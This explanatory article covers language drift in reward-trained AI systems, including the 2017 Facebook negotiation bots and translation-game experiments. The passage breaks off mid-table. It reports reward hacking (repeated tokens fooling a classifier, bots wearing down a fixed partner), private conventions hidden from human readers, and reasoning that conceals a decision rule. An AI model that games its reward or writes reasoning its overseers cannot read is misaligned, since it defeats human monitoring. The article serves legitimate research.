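# Language drift: how training for task reward makes a system's output unreadable to people

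## What language drift is and how reward training allows it

Language drift is a change in how a trained system uses language that takes it away from ordinary human use. For example, a program that has learned English from human examples asks "is it a cat?" in a question-and-answer game, but asks "is cat?" after further training that rewards only success at the game. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and attributes the drift to an order of training that was already standard. A model first learns language from human text, then practises a task, usually with another program. The second stage gives it no incentive to keep the language it learned in the first.

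Language drift drew wide attention in 2017 because of two negotiation bots at Facebook. It has since appeared in translation systems, in programs that describe pictures and, more recently, in the written reasoning of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) quotes a fairly mild current example from "Claudish", a nickname for the house style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge.

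A software engineer would probably follow that sentence, but a newcomer would not. Legibility, meaning how well a given reader can follow a text, depends on the reader, and the reader may be a machine. Text that no person can follow can still be useful to the model that wrote it. Many current models write a reasoning trace, which is the working that comes before the answer. Developers read these traces partly to find out what a model is about to do, and they can't do that if the traces are unreadable to people.

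### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

The usual classification of language drift comes from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020). In the paper's experiments, two programs received the same two cartoon scenes. The speaker was also told which scene was the target and described it, and the listener had to pick out the target from the description alone. A correct pick earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1.

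Structural drift is the loss of grammar or fluency. "Is cat?" is a mild case. In the picture game, one speaker that had started from fluent captions eventually produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Another described a child called Mike as "jenny on the the tent". Lazaridou and colleagues measured structural drift by the probability that an ordinary language model, without access to the pictures, assigns to the message.

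In semantic drift, words stay in use but change meaning. One speaker used "tree" for the ground, so it described a tent on the grass as a tent in a tree. Lu and colleagues quote a case from a translation experiment in which "an old teaching" meant an old man. Such phrases are good English, so a reader without the picture or the source text can't tell that anything is wrong. Detecting the change requires estimating how probable the message is given the thing it describes.

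Pragmatic drift is harder to catch because the message reads normally, but the trained listener acts on it differently from a person. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues allowed a speaker to choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, which kept the messages grammatical and true. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", although Mike had a hat in both pictures. A human listener could only guess which picture was meant, but the trained listener picked correctly. The researchers suggest that the two programs were using the caption to convey something more, perhaps that the hat was yellow or something about the brightness of the pixels. Since a closer reading of the message would not reveal this, they used the gap between the trained listener's success and a human listener's as a proxy for the drift. Lu and colleagues call the same thing functional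 drift, and give the example of an agent that agrees to a deal and then carries out a different trade.

The strangeness of a text therefore doesn't reliably show how much a reader has lost. People can easily understand "Is cat?" despite its bad grammar, but they learn nothing useful from the grammatical sentence "Mike has a hat".

### From imitation to reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities for every token in a text gives the probability of the whole text, and drawing one token after another from them produces new text.

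In the first stage of training the model learns by imitation. Engineers take human texts and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that each word of the example becomes more probable. The quantity to minimise is

`− [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + log p(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …]`

In imitation training, the loss is a sum with one term for each word. If the example is "is it a cat?" and the model gives "it" a low probability after "is", the term for "it" adds a definite amount to the loss. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Imitation therefore pushes each word the model produces toward the wording of the examples, whatever that wording is.

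Imitation does not teach a model to complete tasks. Lu and colleagues note that dialogue systems with only this training tend towards uninformative replies, such as generic locations when a user wants to book a restaurant. The next stage is therefore reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own text, with no example sentences to copy, and receives a score for the result. The score may be the value of a deal, whether the model won a game, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When a program checks only the final answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR). Practice with real people is slow and hard to reproduce, so the partner in conversational tasks is often a second model.

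The simplest rule for turning scores into changes of the model is the policy gradient. Write `p(output)` for the probability of a whole output and `R` for its reward. The aim is to raise the average reward, and the direction in which to move the parameters is

`E[R · grad log p(output)]`

Here `E` is an average over outputs sampled from the model, and `grad log p(output)` is the direction that makes a given output more probable. The average reward is the sum of `p · R` over all possible outputs, so its gradient is the sum of `R · grad p`. Since `grad p` equals `p · grad log p`, that sum is the average of `R · grad log p` over the model's samples. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models with no Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives this identity and a common refinement, in which trainers subtract a baseline, typically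 the average reward, from `R`. Outputs with above-average reward then become more likely and the rest less likely.

`log p(output)` is a sum with one term per word, and the single number `R` multiplies every term. Suppose a model writes 200 words of working followed by the right answer, and receives a reward of 1. The update raises the probability of the answer and, with the same weight, of each of the 200 words before it, including any misspellings and any wrong turns that the model later corrected. If the model had reached the same answer in clipped half-sentences, the update would have made those more likely instead. The update can only change the probabilities of words, so it changes the model's wording even though the reward doesn't measure it.

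### Three reasons why wording might move

This does not show that drift has to happen. If a model starts with good English and earns its rewards while using it, training reinforces good English. Sullivan and Koller likewise say that RLVR provides a setting in which drift can arise but does not cause it by itself. Something else has to change the wording, and researchers have proposed three possible causes.

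The reward may leave the wording unconstrained. Suppose that every output earns the same reward `c`. The expected gradient is then `c` times the sum of `grad p` over all outputs, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. But training estimates this gradient from a batch of samples. If two wordings are equally likely and seven of ten samples happen to use the first, the update favours the first. The expected gradient is still zero after the update, so nothing draws the model back, and over many batches the wording takes a random walk.

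A baseline removes this noise when all ten scores are equal, because each score minus the average is zero. It doesn't help when the scores differ for reasons unrelated to the noise. If five of ten attempts succeed, and an odd word happens to occur in four of the successes and one of the failures, training makes the word more likely even though it didn't affect the result. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, reports results consistent with this. The project trained small models on mathematics under various settings. Several of these, especially high sampling temperatures, which make the choice of each word more random, led to high accuracy alongside nonsensical tokens in the reasoning.

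A second possibility is that the new wording is useful. Shorter text may get more reward, because many set-ups limit or penalise length. A private convention may also give a trained partner more information than plain English would, as "Mike has a hat" evidently did. In this case the expected gradient consistently points towards the new wording, so the model should drift further with more training.

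For reasoning models, the popular version of this explanation is compression. Traces grow long during training on mathematics, long traces are slow and expensive, and pressure to shorten them could make the models drop grammar. *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress* ("CoT" is chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace) accepts that there is good reason to expect this, but offers a small experiment as evidence against it. Its author calls the piece "quick thoughts", and the evidence should be given only limited weight. The repetitions in "it is camping camping" are also hard to explain by efficiency, since repeating a word makes the text longer.

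Lastly, training may reinforce wording that regularly appeared alongside success without contributing to it. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* develops this idea through an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues, in which a model approved or rejected loan applications. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants. Early in training, the model sometimes approved a Canadian by luck after writing some paragraphs about income and employment. The reward then reinforced those paragraphs together with the approval. Later the model learned to apply the rule without writing it down, but the paragraphs stayed because nothing selected against them.

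If that account is right, the trained model should decide about as well without its reasoning. Arditi tested this by forcing the model to give its recommendation at once. With reasoning, its decisions matched the hidden rule 99.5 per cent of the time. Without it, they matched 73.6 per cent of the time under the original instructions and 81.3 per cent under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Arditi concludes that the reasoning was mostly a leftover and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That conclusion seems a little generous. With only two possible recommendations, guessing would be right about half the time if the cases were evenly balanced, so a fall from 99.5 to 73.6 per cent may mean that the reasoning contributed to the decisions.

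A further finding from the loan experiment supports the idea better. Arditi and colleagues varied the hidden rule and counted how often the model mentioned the attribute the rule depended on. Mentions tended to increase if using the attribute had tended to go with correct decisions at the start of training, and to fall if it had gone with wrong ones, as under a perverse rule that approved only applicants with negative net income. The starting model's habits shaped the text even when the text ended up concealing the rule. One commenter on the essay objected that a length penalty should mostly remove these leftover habits, and the author agreed that it probably would.

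All the loan texts were in readable English, so they illustrate how words gain credit but not drift itself. The same mechanism would preserve an odd word as readily as an irrelevant paragraph. Incidental wording gains credit batch after batch because the starting model or the task consistently associates it with success. Unconstrained wording lacks that consistent association, so it changes with chance differences between batches.

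Rewriting the outputs in plain English and comparing training runs from the same starting model can help tell the three explanations apart. If the wording is only unconstrained, rewriting should not lower the reward, and separate runs should drift in different directions. If the odd wording is useful, rewriting should lower the reward. If it is incidental, rewriting should lower the reward little, if at all, but separate runs should share the wording because they inherit the same habits. A lower score after rewriting does not prove that the old wording carried information, because a model may perform worse on any text unlike what it saw in training.

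Several of these explanations can apply at once, and people who have studied the same transcripts disagree about how much each contributes. In a 2026 discussion under the post *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant attributed the odd vocabulary of an OpenAI reasoning model to slow, unchecked drift. A second doubted that drift was likely unless it made the language more expressive, and expected commercial pressure and better training methods to remove language that is less efficient than English. A third expected word meanings to shift by default and length penalties to add compression. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because outsiders seldom know whether a developer has also trained the reasoning directly to look tidy, so a readable trace from a commercial model is weak evidence about what reward alone would have done.

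### The KL penalty and what it can hold

The usual safeguard is to charge the model for moving away from where it began. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a trained model `p` and its starting model `p0`, it is the average of `log(p(z)/p0(z))` over texts `z` that the trained model produces. With a KL penalty, training maximises

`E[R(z)] − beta · KL(p, p0)`

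where the number `beta` sets the price of departure. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which distribution is best under this objective:

`p*(z) = p0(z) · exp(R(z)/beta) / Z`

`Z` is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so `p*(z)` is proportional to `p0(z) · exp(R(z)/beta)`. `p*` maximizes the objective because the objective equals a constant minus `beta` times the divergence between `p` and `p*`, and that divergence is zero, its minimum, when the two are equal. The paper's title refers to a natural reading of the formula, in which the starting model is a prior belief about what text should look like and the reward is evidence that updates it.

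For any two texts the constant cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is the starting ratio times `exp(difference in reward / beta)`. Suppose a model can write the same solution in readable wording or in a private shorthand. The readable wording starts out 100 times as likely, but the shorthand earns 0.05 more reward, perhaps because it leaves more room before a length limit. With `beta` at 0.1, the ratio is multiplied by `exp(−0.5)`, about 0.61, so the readable wording is still about 61 times as likely. With `beta` at 0.01, the factor is `exp(−5)`, about 0.0067, and the ratio falls to about 0.67, so the shorthand is more likely. The two are equally likely at a `beta` of about 0.011.

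If the two wordings earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio stays at 100 to 1 for every positive `beta`. At the optimum, then, even a slight penalty fully prevents the random walk of unconstrained wording. Without a penalty, every division between two equally rewarded wordings is equally good, so the random walk can resume. When the shorthand earns more reward, a trainer who wants to keep the readable version has to make `beta` large enough to outweigh that advantage, and the same `beta` also holds back every other change that would have earned reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley say that some reward almost always has to be given up. Sullivan and Koller have since proved a general result of this kind for drift.

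The formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, and actual runs fall short. Korbak and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters, on six tasks such as including a given word or writing with positive sentiment. Plain policy-gradient training met the targets quickly, but it moved the model far from its starting point and removed much of the variety in its text. A KL penalty capped the movement, but variety still dropped and training was very unstable. The penalty also measures distance from the starting model, not readability. A sound new line of argument can be penalised as heavily as a run of nonsense, and if the starting model writes badly, the penalty helps to preserve the bad writing.

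### Drift and the exploitation of a flawed reward

Some nonsense from reward training also comes from errors in the scoring. In many systems, the score comes from a second neural network that has learned to predict what people prefer or to classify text. This network makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning is good at finding outputs that exploit them. Korbak and colleagues rewarded a model whenever a classifier labelled its text positive or, in a separate task, negative. Citing this work, Sullivan and Koller note that models rewarded by a sentiment classifier can learn to repeat the same token. They exclude such cases from their study of drift as a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

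One way to tell drift from exploitation is to ask whether a perfect judge of the task would still reward the output. No competent reader would take one endlessly repeated word for a favourable review, so a perfect judge would withhold the reward and training would stop reinforcing the behaviour. In the cat example, the guess is right and the game is won, so a perfect judge would give "is cat?" full reward and the drift would continue. A better reward model therefore fixes exploitation but not drift, which requires something that addresses the wording, such as a KL penalty or continued imitation of human text.

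People often confuse drift with exploitation because they look alike in the model's output and come from the same update rule. Both move the model away from its starting distribution, and a KL penalty restrains both. A third effect, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley call distribution collapse, makes them harder to tell apart. They point out that pure reward maximisation has a degenerate optimum even when the reward is flawless, because if one text scores highest, the best policy is to produce that text every time. Collapse reduces fluency and variety and increases repetition, and researchers recognise drift and exploitation by the same signs.

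Pragmatic drift is a borderline case between succeeding at the task and exploiting a flaw in the reward. The listener in the picture game was a neural network, which Lazaridou and colleagues say stood in for the human partner who should ideally have given the reward. If the task is to make that listener choose correctly, then "Mike has a hat" succeeded, and its hidden meaning is a convention between speaker and listener. If the task is to be understood by people, the listener was a flawed substitute for a human judge, and the speaker had learned to exploit that flaw.

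## The Facebook negotiation bots of 2017

In June 2017 Facebook's AI lab released a program that bargained in English over books, hats and balls. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues chose negotiation for *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) because it requires both language and planning, and because success is easy to measure. Their paper discusses language drift only briefly, but the drift made the work famous.

### The task and the training

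Two players see the same five to seven items and have to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and the values are set so that the two can't both score 10. After exchanging messages, each player separately enters the division they think they agreed on. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns. In one game in the paper, a bot valued the single book at 6, the single hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing, while its human partner valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The bot got the book and the hat, scoring 10 points, and the human got the balls, scoring 6.

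The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play the game with each other. This produced 5,808 dialogues, with an average of 6.6 turns per dialogue and 7.6 words per turn. About 80 per cent of them ended in a deal. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict these dialogues word by word, given one player's values, and it wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

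In the second stage, the network practised against another bot and learned from the points it won. It was updated by a policy gradient that used the running average score as its baseline and gave more weight to words near the end of the conversation. If the network scored 8 points on a deal when the average was 6, the last word got a weight of 2, and a word ten steps earlier got `2 × 0.95^10`, or about 1.2.

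At first the researchers updated both bots. They report that this "led to divergence from human language", but the paper gives no example of the language and doesn't measure how far it diverged. To prevent this, they updated only one bot and left its partner as it was after imitation training. The partner couldn't learn a new code, so the learner had to use messages that worked on a network trained on human dialogues. They also did one imitation update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates.

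### Scores against bots and people

Lewis and colleagues also tested planning, both in bots with reward training and in bots without it. Before sending a message, a planning bot generated ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the candidate with the best average result. The table gives average scores out of 10. A failed negotiation counts as zero in every column except the last.

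| Bot | Against the imitation bot | Against people | Human partners' score | Deals with people | Score against people when a deal was reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reward training and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Reward training helped a great deal against the kind of partner the bot had practised with. The paper also claims that reward training beat imitation in negotiations with people, but this is true only if failed negotiations are left out. Counting those, the reward-trained bot scored 4.3 and the imitation bot 4.7.

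The bots' language stayed close to English. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86 on human messages. The researchers had told the workers that their partners were people, and few appeared to notice that they were bots. The workers did notice that the bots trained or planning for reward were stubborn. These bots tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and many people preferred to walk away with nothing. The bot that combined reward training with planning also tended to open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the bot had learned to use these phrases to get its offers accepted, because they usually came at the end of human dialogues, when partners rarely bargained further. This resembles pragmatic drift, since the words are ordinary English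 but the bot used them for their effect on its training partner.

### What Alice and Bob were saying

The best-known sample of the drifted language comes from the press. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), a reprint of an Atlantic article by Adrienne LaFrance, contains twelve lines of an exchange between bots called Bob and Alice. Bob begins with "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. Alice replies "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me".

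Many readers took the repeated words for numbers. The idea goes back to Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper. He told Fast Company that bots invent codewords, and that saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item. Snopes quotes the remark at length. Batra meant it as an illustration and didn't claim to have decoded a message. IFLScience passed on the suggestion but warned that nobody could translate the language to check it. In a Fortune article, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, Kahn (2026) translates one of Bob's lines, "i i can i i i everything else", as a request for three items with the rest going to Alice.

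The transcript gives this reading limited support. Bob's six lines contain three, one, five, one, five and three uses of "i", so the number does vary. But the line that Kahn translates contains five, so the reading works only if the two before "can" don't count. Alice's "to me" hardly varies. It appears eight times after "zero" or "0" and seven times after "a ball", and the longer lines break off on a stray "to". No game under the paper's rules has as many as eight items. Her repetitions look more like a text generator stuck in a loop than a count, although they could have carried some other signal. The wording of the sample is also uncertain, because Fast Company printed Bob's line as "I can can I I everything else", which isn't in the longer transcript.

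A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this sometimes still ended in successful deals. This is the best evidence that the messages carried information, but it is weak without a success rate. Two books, one hat and three balls can be divided in 24 ways, so two bots choosing at random would match about once in 24 games. Bots that matched more often must have coordinated somehow, but not necessarily through the messages. If training had taught Bob always to claim the hat and Alice always to leave it, they could agree with little or no communication.

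A researcher could find out whether the repetitions carried meaning by changing their number in a message and checking whether the partner then chose a different division. Neither the paper nor the researchers' public statements report such a test. Lewis told Snopes that the bots had "a simple language" in some sense, and Facebook's post about the project says they developed their own language for negotiating. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the exchange to Google Translate's output on nonsense input in the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, and thought there was too little information to tell whether it resembled a new human language.

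### The story of the shutdown

Facebook published its post on 14 June, and the first reporters to cover it were curious rather than frightened. LaFrance did write that the researchers had to adjust the model to follow the bots' conversation, which made it sound as though the researchers had lost track of the bots. Fast Company's article appeared on 14 July. The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was an existential threat, and later that month he quarrelled publicly about it with Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg.

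By the end of July the two stories had merged. NDTV's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* opens with the quarrel and then reports, citing the website Tech Times, that Facebook had been forced to shut down the system because "things got out of hand". On 1 August the story reached the British newspapers. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) lists the Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph among those with alarmist headlines.

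Batra had already replied on 31 July in a Facebook post, which Netimperative quotes. He called some of the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and said that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as shutting down AI. If it were, he argued, every researcher who stops a job on a machine would be shutting down AI. Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and the project was still running. The team wanted to build bots that could talk to people, so when some experiments produced bots that didn't use English as people do, it stopped those experiments and changed the method.

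The headlines had a small basis in fact, because the researchers did stop some runs, but the rest of the story doesn't fit the dates. The June paper already described both measures against drift. Facebook released the code to the public with the paper, six weeks before the supposed emergency, and probably wouldn't have done so if the program had frightened it.

Some corrections made unsupported claims of their own. Kahn rightly rejects the shutdown story, but says the bots' shorthand conveyed meaning efficiently and that they settled on it because it was the most efficient way to negotiate. Nobody has shown either claim, and Alice's lines are about 20 words long, while the human players' averaged fewer than eight. Batra told Kahn that people keep looking for meaning and agency in behaviour that has a mechanistic explanation.

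### Later experiments and the cause of the drift

Batra's explanation, which Snopes quotes from Fast Company, was that "there was no reward to sticking to English". That supports the first of the three possible causes of drift, a reward that leaves the wording unconstrained. It explains why nothing prevented the change, but not why the bots moved towards these particular phrases. The phrases may have been useful as a code, or training may have reinforced them only because they happened to appear in successful negotiations. Nobody has published a comparison of separate runs, or a test in which the messages were rewritten in plain English, so the evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

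Later experiments with the same game showed that bots can become strange and repetitive without developing a private code. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a bot with the Facebook team's code, using a fixed partner and no imitation updates. Human partners rated the bot 1.7 out of 5 for reasonable human behaviour, against 3.8 before reward training, and the share of games that ended in a deal fell from 70 to 33 per cent. The bot typically picked an offer and then repeated a sentence such as "i need the ball." The fixed partner couldn't have learned a code, but it often gave in after a few turns of insistence, whereas people didn't. When He and colleagues rewarded equal outcomes instead of the bot's own points, the conversations stayed fairly natural, with a rating of 3.2 and deals in 79 per cent of games. Most of that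 bot's offers were reasonable, and its partners accepted them at once.

Adding imitation updates did not reliably prevent this behaviour. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) describes an attempt to reproduce the Facebook results with a different network and the same four-to-one mixture. The average reward rose from 3.75 to 7.61, but perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23, and the number of different replies the bot used across the test games fell from 109 to 5. The bot had learned to ask for the hat and the ball several times, because the simulated partner would then give way. This is closer to exploiting a flawed reward than to language drift, because a more realistic partner would have refused.

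Meanwhile, two members of the original team had changed the design. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) argue that the same parameters control both what the bot says and how it says it, so an update meant to improve the bargaining also alters the English. Their new bot first chose one of 50 learned message types and then put it into words. Reward training changed only the parameters for choosing the type, not those for wording. They report that the bot's rewards rose substantially while its language stayed human-like. The 2019 study used a similar separation and reached a reward of 7.27 with a perplexity of 6.14 and 202 different replies, so keeping the language readable reduced the reward only slightly in this game.

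Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the arrangement that had caused the drift, in which both sides learn. They had two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, play 500 games per round, kept the dialogues with above-average scores, and trained the model to imitate them. After ten rounds, its average score against people had risen from 0.8 to 4.9, and it reached a deal with them in 76.5 per cent of games, up from 13.3 per cent. Dialogues became shorter and the vocabulary shrank, but people could still bargain with it. When the researchers rewarded both players for their combined points, the dialogues grew longer and the vocabulary held steady or expanded.

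Training both sides therefore doesn't always make the language unreadable. GPT-3.5 had already trained on far more English than the 2017 network, which had learned from a few thousand short dialogues, and much of its improvement came from following the game's rules and making fewer errors. It also had only ten rounds in which to drift, and it learned by imitating whole dialogues rather than by policy gradient. The experiment can't show which of these differences kept its English usable.

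## A translation game in which the English in the middle decays

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there is no correct wording to compare a message with. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a translation game that provides one.

### How the game works

One neural network, the sender, translates French into English, and a second, the receiver, translates that English into German. The researchers first trained each network separately on human translations of TED talks, so both began with ordinary English. They then trained the pair on the French and German captions of about 30,000 photographs, withholding the English captions.

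In each round the sender reads a French caption and writes an English message. The receiver sees only this message and assigns a probability to the human German caption. The sender's reward is

`log p(German caption | English message)`

and a policy gradient adjusts the sender to raise it. Suppose one message leads the receiver to give the correct German a probability of 0.01, and another leads it to give 0.02. The better message earns log 2, or about 0.69, more, whether or not it is English. Meanwhile the receiver learns by imitation to produce the German caption from whatever the sender writes, so it can adapt to a change in the sender's usage.

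After training, the researchers measured the drift by comparing the sender's messages with the withheld English captions. They used BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. Good paraphrases lose points, so a low score doesn't by itself mean a sentence is unreadable. But a large fall during training shows that the messages have moved away from what a human translator would write. The BLEU score for the German output shows how well the pair performs its task.

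The researchers also had to cut off each message at the length of the French caption. The sender was not rewarded for stopping and tended to repeat the same word, and this padding alone would have lowered its BLEU score.

### The scores and the sentences

The table gives the main results. "Language-model term" and "image term" are additions to the reward.

| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
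|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Receiver only, sender fixed | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, German reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With image term | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With language-model term (Wikipedia text) | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With both terms (Wikipedia text) | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| With language-model term (photo captions) | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| With both terms (photo captions) | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Under the German reward alone, the German improved by about 8 points while the English lost more than half its score. Training only the receiver gave 6 of those 8 points, so much of the German improvement didn't depend on changing the English.

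Two captions show what happened to the messages.

| Version | Old man | Football player |
|---|---|---|
| Human English | an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table | a football player in red and white is talking to a coach |
| German reward alone | a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table | a player football american football american and red talking a coach a |
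| With language-model term | a old man in a jacket looking on the table . "" | a player of white and red talking to a coach . """ |
| With both terms | an old man in a black jacket looking on the table . | a football player in white and red talking to a coach . |

Despite the "old teaching", the receiver produced a good German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table.

One trained sender also used "punk" for a child. It described a child sitting on a rock as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the receiver's German matched the human caption word for word. The sender used "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions whose human English contained "child". Lee and colleagues found no training example that linked the two words, so the networks must have developed this usage during the game. A person could learn to read this kind of semantic drift, but only by comparing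 many messages with their sources.

### Why natural-sounding English isn't enough

An obvious remedy is to reward the sender for writing English. Lee and colleagues trained a separate language model on human text and added its judgement of each message to the reward:

`log p(German caption | message) + beta · log p_LM(message)`

`beta` sets how much fluency counts. The added term acts much like part of a KL penalty, but it doesn't include the French caption, so a fluent message earns the same bonus whether or not it translates the caption. The paper illustrates the problem with "democracy is a political system" as a message meaning two elephants and a lion. If the sender and receiver both adopted that convention, the German would be right even though the fluent English mistranslated the French.

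The actual results were less extreme. The language-model term raised the English score from 12.4 to 21.6 with a model trained on Wikipedia, and to 25.1 with one trained on photo captions, but it mostly improved grammar. Lee and colleagues counted how often the sender produced a word of a given type when the human translation contained it. With the language-model term, the rate more than doubled for full stops and the word "to", and rose from 57 to 72 per cent for determiners such as "the". The rate barely changed for nouns (38 to 39 per cent) and verbs (17 to 18), and fell from 32 to 21 per cent for adjectives. In the example of the old man's jacket, the ungrammatical message included "black", but the more fluent one left it out, and so did the receiver's German.

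The sender trained on the German reward alone also used common words too rarely, perhaps because they do little to distinguish one caption from another. Adding the language-model term made the sender use them too often. A language model gives common words a high probability, so adding them is an easy way to sound natural. The sender especially overused quotation marks, which are common in the texts used to train language models but rare in photo captions.

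The image term was meant to protect the meaning of the messages. It gave the sender extra reward when its message matched the photograph behind the French caption, as scored by a network that had learned to match photographs with English captions. A sender that calls a child a punk should lose reward, because the network learned its English from human captions. With both terms, recall rose to 43 per cent for nouns, 26 per cent for verbs and 33 per cent for adjectives, and the researchers found no swaps like "punk" for "child".

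Lee and colleagues conclude that a sender needs both constraints, one on form and one on meaning. The scores support this, but they also show that the text used to train the language model matters a great deal. A model trained on photo captions scored higher without images (25.1) than one trained on Wikipedia did with them (23.7). The matching network had also learned from English captions in Flickr30k, which supplied the game's photographs, so the image term brought in a good deal of human English about very similar scenes.

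The additions also raised the German score, from 24.5 to as much as 28.1 with a language model trained on all the available text. The researchers suggest that the additions confine the sender's search to a smaller and more stable set of messages. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, the sender has about 10^43 possible ten-token messages, and learning from a single score per message is a poor way to explore them. Sullivan and Koller's result that limiting drift limits reward applies to the best score any model could reach, and this sender was well short of that.

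These scores suggest that the odd wording wasn't useful overall, since better English went with better German. Some of it may still have helped in particular cases. The repeated "american" in the football message probably helped the receiver identify the sport, and the German translation correctly describes an American football player. The grounded message reads well but omits the word, and its German translation describes a soccer player.

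### Seeded iterated learning

In 2020 Lu and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs neither images nor a separate language model. They call it seeded iterated learning. Each cycle starts from a sender and receiver called the students, which at first are simply the pretrained networks. In the translation game a cycle runs as follows:

1. Copy the students. The copies are called the teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the task for 4,000 updates, with only the German scored.
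3. Have the teacher sender translate French captions, always choosing the most probable next word, and train the student sender to imitate these translations for 200 updates.
4. Hold the student sender fixed and train the student receiver for 300 updates to understand it. Then start again with the improved students.

The student sender never receives the task reward directly. It learns about the task only from the teacher's sentences, and which of the teacher's habits it picks up depends on the short imitation stage.

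The idea comes from the linguist Simon Kirby's research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner who hears only a limited number of examples can pick up a rule, because many examples follow it, but will miss most arbitrary exceptions. Over generations the exceptions tend to disappear. Lu and colleagues limit the number of imitation updates instead of the number of examples. The student may need only 200 updates to learn a useful word that the teacher has picked up and uses consistently, but a string of stray syllables that appears in a few messages has little consistent pattern for the student to learn.

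Some of their measurements support this account. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned the student's messages a higher probability than the teacher's, even though the student had learned only from the teacher's messages. When the researchers stopped the cycles partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English score soon fell steeply while the German score kept rising.

But imitation favours any regular usage, whether or not it is English. A teacher that always wrote "punk" for a child would be as easy to imitate as one that always wrote "child". Lu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that when iterated learning uses a fresh learner each time, the final language doesn't depend on the initial one, so they start each cycle with the previous student, which already has most of its English. They also tried returning to the original pretrained network each time,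 but the German score soon stopped improving.

### Results in a toy game and in translation

Lu and colleagues first tested the method in a small signalling game named after the philosopher David Lewis. The sender sees an object with five properties, each of which can take five values, and describes it in five words so that the receiver can reconstruct it. The correct language has 25 words, one for each value. The researchers taught the networks this language using only ten objects, let them practise on 30 others, and tested them on the remaining objects, roughly 3,100 in all.

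Both networks started with about 65 per cent of the words and properties right. Practice with the task reward alone raised both figures, but the receiver reconstructed more properties than the sender named correctly, so some wrong words had become part of a private code. In one run, the word for one value gradually took over the meaning of another. Seeded iterated learning scored clearly higher on both measures. All the methods solved the 30 practice objects perfectly, so seeded iterated learning was better only on new objects. The toy game is therefore better evidence that imitation helps a small language to generalise than that it prevents a good language from decaying.

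The translation game is closer to that second question. Lu and colleagues used the same data as the 2019 study but replaced the policy gradient with a method that passes the receiver's error back through the sender's choice of words. They compared their method with supervised self-play, which mixes task training with continued imitation of the original human translations, much as the Facebook team did. The weight in the table is how much this imitation counts in training.

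| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Receiver only, sender fixed | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| Task alone | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| Task alone, message length limited | 23.4 | 26.9 |
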